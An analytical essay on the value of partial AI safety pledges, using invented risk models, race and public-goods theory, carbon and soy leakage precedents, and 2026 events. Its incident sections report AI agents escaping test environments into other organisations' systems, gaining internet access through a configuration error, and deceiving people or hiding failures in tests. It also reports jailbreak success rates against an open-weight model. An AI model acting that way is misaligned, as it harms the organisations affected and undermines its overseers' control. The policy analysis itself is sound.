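The case for governments threatening outsiders with tariffs or chip bans depends partly on how much risk is left once the willing developers have signed. Nobody can calculate that risk, because nobody knows how likely any developer is to cause a disaster. But an example with invented numbers can show where the four positions disagree and how large each effect would have to be to change the answer.

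### Five developers and a pledge

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster over the next few years. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 per cent, so the total risk is 9.6 per cent. If three of them sign a pledge and halve their risk, the total falls to 6.8 per cent.

The pledge has removed more than a quarter of the risk without any help from the two outsiders. But even if the three signatories became perfectly safe, the outsiders would still leave a risk of 4 per cent.

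The pledge may also raise the outsiders' own risk through displacement. This would cancel the pledge's benefit if each outsider's risk rose by about three-quarters, to about 3.5 per cent.

That margin is much smaller if the pledge reduces the signatories' risk only slightly. If it cuts each signatory's risk by only a tenth, a rise in the outsiders' risk from 2 to 2.3 per cent cancels the benefit.

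| Situation | Each signatory | Each outsider | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge and no law | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Signatories halve their risk | 1% | 2% | 6.8% |
| The same, but outsiders take more risk | 1% | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Signatories cut their risk by a tenth | 1.8% | 2% | 9.1% |
| Signatories become perfectly safe | 0% | 2% | 4.0% |
| A law halves everyone's risk | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |

The last row accounts for crowding out. Suppose the law has a 70 per cent chance of passing if nobody signs a pledge. The expected risk is then 70 per cent of 4.9 plus 30 per cent of 9.6, or 6.3 per cent. This is slightly lower than the risk with a pledge and no chance of a law.

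With the pledge in place, the risk is 4.9 per cent if the law passes and 6.8 per cent if it doesn't. If the law has a 26 per cent chance of passing, the average risk is 6.3 per cent, about the same as without the pledge. So the pledge does harm only if it cuts the law's chance from 70 per cent to below about 26 per cent, which would be a surprisingly large effect for a voluntary promise. But if signatories cut their risk by only a tenth, the pledge does harm if it cuts the law's chance to below 66 per cent.

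Two moderate effects can also combine to make the pledge harmful, even if neither would do so alone. If each outsider's risk rises to 2.5 per cent while there is no law, the pledge that halves signatories' risk does harm once the chance of a law falls below about 51 per cent.

Someone who thinks a partial agreement is better than none is therefore relying on signatories to cut their risk by a lot. A critic who fears false assurance can accept the 6.8 per cent and still worry about the law's chance of passing. People who think restraint helps the less careful expect the outsiders' risk to approach 3.5 per cent, and those who want to bind outsiders care most about the 4 per cent that the other three's promises cannot remove. Nobody knows these quantities nearly as precisely as the example suggests.

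### What the law can reach

The most important assumption is that the law binds all five developers, but a national law may not reach foreign ones. If both outsiders are abroad and sell nothing in the country, the law achieves exactly what the pledge does, so a pledge that halves signatories' risk can't do harm by crowding out the law.

Even if the law would cover one of the two outsiders, this pledge leaves a lower expected risk. The law would reduce the risk to 5.9 per cent, but because it has only a 70 per cent chance of passing, the expected risk is 7.0 per cent. With the pledge, the risk is 6.8 per cent even if the pledge leaves the law no chance of passing.

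This makes crowding out a more serious worry for some agreements than for others. Congress could bind Microsoft, which didn't sign the White House Accord, but it has far less power over DeepSeek.

But the comparison favours the pledge because it assumes that companies obey a promise as well as they obey a law. If the pledge cuts signatories' risk by a tenth and the law would halve it, the pledge can do harm by crowding out the law, even when the law would cover neither outsider. The law's chance of passing would only have to fall from 70 per cent to below about 63 per cent.

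The example also treats the five risks as equal and independent, but developers that copy each other's methods may share a flaw, so one mistake could endanger everybody at once. The example also leaves out the precautions other people take. A hospital that believes AI companies have made their models safe might put off securing its own computers, which would be false security even if it had no effect on any law.

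### Harms that add up and harms set by the least careful

In the example, every developer adds to the total risk, so every developer that becomes safer reduces it. Some dangers don't work like that. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes, and described two other possibilities. If xᵢ is the safety effort of developer i, and X is the safety that everyone gets, the three rules are:

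- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X is the smallest of the xᵢ
- Best shot: X is the largest of the xᵢ

Accidents inside AI companies are close to the first case. If OpenAI's agents break into somebody's systems, that harm adds to any harm Google's agents cause, and better controls at OpenAI prevent some of it regardless of what Google does.

Much of the risk of deliberate misuse remains when some developers do not sign. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model that will give it. If three developers refuse and two don't, the three stop only the criminals who don't bother to switch. Restraint by the leading developers therefore protects people only until someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

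Safety research can resemble the third case, since one laboratory may discover a technique that all the others can copy. A single careful developer's work then keeps its full value no matter who else stays out of the agreement.

Hirshleifer showed that people come much closer to providing enough of a public good under the weakest-link rule than under summation. The climate model of N equal actors, where b measures the benefit of effort and c its cost, shows why. Under summation, an actor working alone stops at b/c, although the group would be best off if each actor went to Nb/c. Under the weakest-link rule, any effort above that of the actor doing least is wasted, so the group does best if everyone stops at b/c. An actor that expects the others to go that far will want to do the same.

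In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory with players who moved in turn. The results strongly confirmed its predictions, including that free-riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

This may offer little comfort in AI, because the actors in the model all want the same thing equally. A developer that thinks the danger is a tenth as large will stop at a tenth of the effort, and the others then gain nothing by doing more. It is also stable for everyone to do nothing, because a developer that acts alone makes an effort without raising the minimum. The model again leaves out the advantage of overtaking a more careful rival.

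### How long the delay lasts

The risk of misuse depends on how soon a capability that careful developers restrict appears in a model whose use nobody can control. Researchers estimate this delay by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI made a general estimate of the lag behind the frontier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), gave one for cyberattacks. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has tested individual Chinese models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* report further results.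 In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a newer figure from Epoch AI. The GLM models in the table come from Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu.

| Estimate | Open-weight models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available, on general capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on general capability | About 8 months |
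| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 on cyber |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5 per cent of repeated resamplings of the scores. Epoch AI's stricter test required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright.

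Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Leading companies also do not release some of their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap if the testers use Chinese models hosted by companies that run them badly.

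AISI ran two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks, ranging from those a technically trained beginner could manage to those that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. In the second, models had to work through whole simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

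AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks, and these lack the active defenders that real networks may have. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Its results also can't support conclusions about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

The gap shows no clear trend. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four. The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement. According to Interconnects, CAISI and Epoch AI also run the models in simple setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that when a security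 firm tested models in its own system, two open-weight Chinese models matched or beat all five closed ones, none of which came from Anthropic.

Models now improve a lot in a few months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the leading closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the models behind them can. The next two models AISI reported on were well above the trend.

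These estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not outsiders with signatories. Google did not sign the Paris Call. On Epoch AI's index, its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If Google dropped its safeguards, restraint by the companies that signed would cause hardly any delay.

### What defenders did with the time

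One developer has already come close to matching a dangerous capability that another had restricted. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The Straits Times reported that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos.

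Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that defenders used the head start from Anthropic's restraint to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

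Finding a vulnerability protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

How well defenders use a delay can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unguarded model creates a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month, or 21 per cent over two years. A five-month delay reduces the two-year risk to 17 per cent. If defenders also use those five months to halve the monthly risk, the two-year risk falls to 9 per cent.

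Open-weight models can help defenders too. Baptista and Chen reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones, although the open ones end the delay.

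Z.ai, the company that ended the delay, is also hard to classify as an outsider. It had signed the Seoul commitments, the agreement with the most demanding promise about dangerous models, under its earlier name, Zhipu, and it put off GLM-5.3's release by two weeks for more safety testing.

### Where the danger appeared in 2026

The AI agents known to have escaped their developers' control in 2026 came largely from companies that had signed safety pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which agents left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems, and independent researchers reported other cases, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Nautilus, citing Axios, reports that companies and researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents by the end of September, but it doesn't say how many were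 serious.

Chinese agents have also misbehaved, but mainly in tests. The Straits Times reported in October that Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which Chinese agents deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. There was no evidence that any agent had escaped its operator's control.

We can't conclude from disclosed incidents that signatories are more dangerous than outsiders, because companies that sign pledges may also look harder for incidents and disclose more of what they find. If a signatory had five incidents and disclosed four, while an outsider had ten and disclosed one, the signatory would look four times as dangerous in the public record despite having half as many incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic also build some of the most capable agents, which gives them more opportunities for this kind of accident.

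Singer pointed out that by January 2025, most companies producing powerful generative models had signed either the Seoul commitments or the Chinese ones. Almost any incident involving a leading model would therefore involve a developer that had signed at least one of them.

The incidents show that some of the danger comes from signatories, which could make a pledge more valuable. In the example of five developers, suppose the three signatories start at 3 per cent each and the two outsiders at 0.5 per cent each. The total is still 9.6 per cent, but it falls to 5.4 per cent if the signatories halve their risk. If the signatories start at 1 per cent each and the outsiders at 3.5 per cent, the same pledge lowers the total only to 8.3 per cent. Both reductions assume that signatories halve their risk, which signing doesn't guarantee.

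All this concerns accidents. The disclosed incidents are much weaker evidence about misuse, because criminals who download an open-weight model have no reason to report how they use it, and its developer can't monitor their copies.

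## Whether dangerous work moves to those outside

A pledge that makes its signatories safer can still do harm if it makes outsiders more dangerous. In the example of five developers, the benefit disappears if each outsider's risk rises by about three-quarters. Nobody has measured how AI developers respond when a rival holds back. The closest evidence comes from models of races, agreements on carbon and soy, and a few pauses in 2026.

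### How danger could move

Customers, staff and investment can leave a careful developer for a careless one. Suppose signatories turn away 100 risky jobs and 60 of them go to outsiders. If outsiders do the work as safely as the signatories would have, the total danger from these jobs falls by 40 per cent. If each job is twice as dangerous when an outsider does it, the total rises by 20 per cent. In general, the total rises when the share of jobs that move, multiplied by how many times as dangerous each becomes, is greater than one.

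That sum leaves out the more capable models that the outsider may build with the customers' money. The effect of staff moving is harder to predict, because a safety researcher who changes employer may make the new employer safer.

An outsider may also speed up when a rival slows down, because it sees a chance to take the lead. This adds to the danger if the outsider neglects safety to save time or reaches a dangerous capability sooner. But the outsider might instead slow down, because a company under less pressure from its rivals has less reason to rush.

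Outsiders also copy what leading developers release and publish, so when a leading developer slows down, outsiders have less to copy and in this respect slow down too. An agreement would increase the danger from copying only if it made signatories reveal more about how to build capable systems than they otherwise would, while copying of safety tests reduces the danger.

### A race in which the winner sets the risk

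*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. The three researchers worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival.

Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

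A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one team considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε:

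- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be less safe, so it expects to lose ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and no team then wants to change its safety level. If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with μ, because a team gains less by reducing safety when capability mostly decides the race.

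Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. With μ equal to 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
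| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams can make the race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In every row of the table, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams already know their own capability, learning everyone else's makes the race safer at an enmity of 0.5 and no more dangerous at 1. With a larger μ, sharing this knowledge can make the race more dangerous, which is a problem for agreements like the Paris Call, in which developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities. But the race model leaves out some benefits of disclosure, such as letting other people prepare for a dangerous AI model.

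Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include pledges, but we can add one. Take two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, with μ and e both equal to 1. Without a pledge, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team binds itself to complete safety and the other knows this, the outsider wins with probability 1 − s²/2, where s is its own safety level. It therefore chooses the s that maximises s(1 − s²/2), which is about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent.

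The pledge makes the outsider more careful, because it no longer has to take as many risks to win, and this is the opposite of displacement. The outsider wins two-thirds of the time, but the signatory is also better off, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25.

In this model, a second outsider removes much of this benefit. If one of three teams makes the pledge, the other two still have to beat each other, and each chooses a safety level of about 0.48. The chance of disaster falls from 67 per cent to about 50 per cent. The signatory wins less than 4 per cent of the time and is worse off than if it had raced.

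These results depend on a promise that everyone believes and a race with a single finish line. They also assume that only the winner can do harm, which is false of AI today, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Promises with penalties

Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues have studied similar races with evolutionary models, in which strategies with high payoffs spread through a population. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) sets out the basic version, in which two players share a benefit, b, from selling AI products in each of many rounds. A safe player pays a cost, c, while an unsafe player pays nothing and works s times as fast. The faster player takes a larger share of the benefit.

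For example, let b be 4, c be 1 and s be 1.5. Two safe players earn 1 each per round. If one of them becomes unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Two unsafe players earn 2 each. Before counting the cost of any disaster, a player always earns more by being unsafe.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds an option for two players to commit, before they start, to being safe in every round. The commitment stands only if both agree. A player that refuses can be unsafe without punishment, but one that commits and then breaks the commitment risks a penalty that slows it down. Either the other player imposes the penalty and is slowed down too, or an institution such as the EU or the United Nations imposes it.

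A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that this arrangement produces high levels of whatever behaviour is best for the whole group. The freedom to refuse is useful because requiring safety measures everywhere could hold back work that isn't dangerous enough to need them.

This is encouraging for voluntary agreements, but the agreement in the model differs from real ones in two ways. In the model, someone notices a broken promise and can slow down the offender, whereas the White House Accord has no penalties. The model's commitments also lapse when the other player refuses, so a careful player never has to keep its word while a careless one races ahead. The companies that signed in Seoul made their promises without that condition, although DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed out. The model therefore supports conditional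 promises with penalties, but offers little support for a partial agreement without conditions or penalties.

### A pause while a rival carries on

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the case that worries American officials most, in which a leading country pauses and a follower doesn't. The follower advances at speed a through its own research. It also copies the leader, and copying closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap between them, G, each month. The follower's total speed is therefore a + δG.

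When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, it catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where G is the initial gap, a is the speed of that research and δ is the monthly rate at which copying closes the gap. In Gan's main example, which also allows research to speed up, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying. It takes 12 months to catch up, so the leader can pause for twice as long as its lead.

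The same six-month lead would last less time between similar rivals. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't rely on copying would close it in 4.4 months. This case may describe OpenAI and Anthropic better than it describes the United States and China.

Gan then compared several policies for the leader while the follower keeps racing. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends once the first country builds an AI that surpasses top human experts. It might if, for example, the winner could stop the loser's programme.

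| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months and use the computing power for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keep the monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling makes things worse because of its timing. Most of the danger in Gan's example comes in the last three months of an 18-month period of rapid progress. An early pause lets the leader learn about safety while its models are still fairly weak, whereas a ceiling slows the leader near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. The chance of a catastrophe that starts with the follower rises from 13 per cent to 47 per cent. It rises because the follower gets further before anyone finishes,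 even though it hasn't taken the leader's customers or changed its plans.

If the follower joins the 12-month pause, the risk falls only from 29 to 27 per cent. The larger benefit of its joining is that the pause can last longer. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7 per cent, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead.

Gan invented or borrowed most of the inputs for illustration. The starting figure, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in the leading country at full speed, comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also keeps the follower on a fixed path, so it can't show how much more the follower would spend in response to the leader stopping.

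Two other recent models of the choice to join an agreement have only two players, so neither includes a third party to which dangerous work could move. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race might still prefer a treaty, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks a disaster is. If it doesn't prefer a treaty, the weaker state could offer concessions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence as one decision by each country, in a race that ends when somebody wins, though it acknowledges that in reality the loser might carry on.

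### Carbon under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for most rich countries and none for developing ones such as China. The United States never ratified it. Economists can therefore check whether carbon-intensive production moved to countries without limits.

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) estimated how much carbon dioxide was emitted abroad to make each country's imports. An earlier version of the research combined trade records with data on carbon emissions from 12 sectors in 38 countries between 1995 and 2005. Aichele and Felbermayr also had to allow for a selection effect.

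One of their methods, which appears in a 2018 presentation by Felbermayr, used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto limits. A country that joins one treaty is more likely to join another, but membership of the court shouldn't change what the country's factories emit.

Aichele and Felbermayr found that accepting a limit on carbon emissions raised the carbon embodied in a country's imports from countries without limits by around 8 per cent. The carbon per unit of value in those imports also rose by about 3 per cent. Some polluting production had moved to countries without limits.

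The 8 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of the direct gain was lost. Suppose a country cuts its own emissions from 100 tonnes to 90. If its imports from countries without limits had caused 30 tonnes of emissions, an 8 per cent rise adds 2.4 tonnes, which cancels about a quarter of the cut. If those imports had caused 125 tonnes, the same rise adds 10 tonnes and cancels all of it.

Felbermayr (2018) found that the Kyoto Protocol reduced emissions within committed countries' borders but did not affect their carbon footprints, which count the emissions caused by everything a country consumes, wherever it is made. Taken at face value, this means the emissions shifted abroad were about as large as the reduction at home.

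That would be a very discouraging precedent, but the footprints may have fallen by too little for the study to detect. The comparison also ends in 2007, a year before countries had to start meeting their limits. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 increased its exports during the same years, and that effect is hard to separate fully from the effect of the limits.

Customers might move to rivals even more readily in AI than in steel, because switching models is faster than finding a new steel supplier. But much of the danger from a frontier developer comes from training and testing models inside the company. That danger doesn't move with the customers, so OpenAI's agents would have been no safer if the company had sold less.

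### Soy from the Amazon

The Amazon soy moratorium is a better comparison in one respect, because companies adopted it voluntarily. In 2006, after pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, the main soy traders agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared Amazon land. The rule later covered all land cleared after July 2008, according to WTOP News' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* (2026). Satellites and farm registries showed who was clearing forest. Traders had to stop buying from farms that broke the rule, and independent auditors checked their supplier lists every year.

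Deforestation fell by 69 per cent between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities the scheme monitored, according to the Brazilian group Imaflora. Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* cites Greenpeace as saying that the share of new soy cultivation on deforested land fell from 30 per cent before the agreement to 4 per cent by July 2025.

Neither figure estimates how much forest the moratorium saved. Deforestation fell across the Amazon for several years after reaching record levels, and government policy also affected it. The figures also exclude any clearing that moved elsewhere. Soy grew mainly on former cattle pasture, according to Imaflora, so ranchers who gave up that land may have cleared forest for new pasture. Farmers could also clear land in the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the rainforest, where the moratorium didn't apply.

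LatestLY's *Brazil's Soy Industry Gives Deforestation a Green Light* reports that the area planted with soy in the Brazilian Amazon has more than tripled since 2008, growing by 7.28 million hectares. The article presents this as a large increase in clearing for soy, but if Imaflora is right about the pasture, soy farmers did not need to clear new land for most of the growth.

Deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon reached its lowest level in a decade in 2025, so it is unlikely that all the clearing just moved to other parts of the rainforest. A smaller shift within the Amazon, or a shift to the Cerrado, is still possible. The direct gain therefore looks large, but we can't calculate the net gain without measuring how much clearing moved.

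The moratorium had an advantage over Kyoto because it restricted buyers. A farmer who cleared forest lost access to some of the largest traders, whereas Kyoto restricted producers in some countries but left their customers free to buy elsewhere. The closest equivalent to the moratorium in AI would be an agreement among cloud companies or large corporate customers not to host or buy models that had failed a safety test.

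The moratorium has now largely collapsed, though rival traders weren't the main cause. Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, ended tax benefits for participating companies on 1 January 2026. The state's soy farmers' association valued those benefits at about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year. ABIOVE, the association of the largest traders, announced its withdrawal within days. Brazil's competition authority had also been investigating the signatories as a possible cartel. AI developers that want to agree on a slower pace also worry about antitrust law.

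On 12 August 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld state laws that deny tax benefits to participants in the moratorium, according to Mongabay's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws* (2026). The court also found the moratorium constitutional, so companies may still take part if they are willing to lose those benefits.

Brasil 247's *Varejo europeu mantém veto à soja da Amazônia após saída da moratória* reports that in January, Tesco, Aldi, Lidl and other European supermarkets told the traders they would keep the rule and refuse soy from Amazon land cleared after 2008. Brazilian law still prohibits trade in soy from illegally cleared land, so the moratorium's end mainly affects forest that owners may legally clear.

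The Brazilian research institute IPAM estimated in a preliminary study that ending the Amazon Soy Moratorium could increase Amazon deforestation by up to 30 per cent by 2045. BusinessGreen's *WWF warns end of Amazon Soy Moratorium could fuel 1.4 million hectares* (2026) cites research that estimates up to 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing if nothing replaces the moratorium. If deforestation rises and other policies stay the same, the increase will be better evidence of what the moratorium achieved than the decline while it was in force.

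### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work while their rivals were free to continue. No agreement required these pauses, but they are the closest cases in AI to one-sided restraint.

| Developer and dates | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products |
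| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests in which agents tried to escape |
| OpenAI, announced on 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development and testing |
| Anthropic, November to January, announced on 30 November | Pretraining of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

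OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that the Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products had continued.

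OpenAI's September pause in training began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate problem. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026).

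Anthropic's delay was a precaution. Amodei said no incident had caused it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He said the company would extend the delay if its security work had not progressed enough by January.

Rivals kept releasing models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, eight days into OpenAI's second pause and the same day OpenAI announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists further launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7 and 8 October, after that pause ended.

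No public evidence shows that a pause caused any of these launches. Anthropic could hardly have trained, tested and released Sonnet 5.5 in eight days, so work on the model must have been well under way before OpenAI stopped. Anthropic might have brought the release forward to win OpenAI's customers, but nobody has produced a document or a witness suggesting that it did.

Commentators disagreed about what the other companies were doing in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Mark Zuckerberg's argument that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), published the same day, said that all the frontier companies seemed to have paused. If Siegler was right, OpenAI's rivals did not rush to take advantage of its pause. But the attack on Hugging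 Face may have frightened all of them, in which case they would have slowed down even if OpenAI had not.

There is also little evidence on whether staff or investors move to developers outside an agreement. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Those people changed jobs without leaving the company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay, so the sale doesn't show how investors react to a pause.

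The pauses were too short for some kinds of displacement to appear. A competitor that responded by training a larger model would need months to finish it, and would also have to know about the pause. OpenAI first described its two-week pause in August after it had happened, so rivals had no chance to plan around it.

Because the pauses were partial, they also gave rivals little advantage. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay gives them only a few days. OpenAI's new monitoring may matter more to its competitors, because it takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival without similar checks avoids this extra computing for as long as OpenAI keeps its monitoring in place.

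Even a large response by rivals would be hard to detect during a pause of only a few weeks. Suppose rivals together release one important model every two weeks on average, at random times, and a pause makes them work 50 per cent faster. The chance of at least two releases during a two-week pause rises from about 26 per cent to 44 per cent. An observer therefore could not tell from seeing two releases, or none, whether the pause had sped rivals up.

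Anthropic's delay could be more informative, because its rivals learned of it while it was under way and it may last beyond January. To detect displacement, researchers would need to know whether those rivals expanded their training runs, hired Anthropic's staff or cut their safety tests after 30 November. Most of that information is private. The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could see some of it, but the developers most likely to take advantage of a pause may be those that have not let evaluators in.

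## Whether signatories do what they signed

A pledge's value depends largely on how much it makes signatories reduce the risk they create. Researchers have checked whether AI companies keep their promises, but nobody has measured how much the companies would have done anyway. The best evidence on how much a pledge changes behavior comes from an older one in the chemical industry.

### The White House commitments

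The most detailed audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the commitments that companies made at the White House from July 2023. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

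Wang and colleagues scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024, so press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

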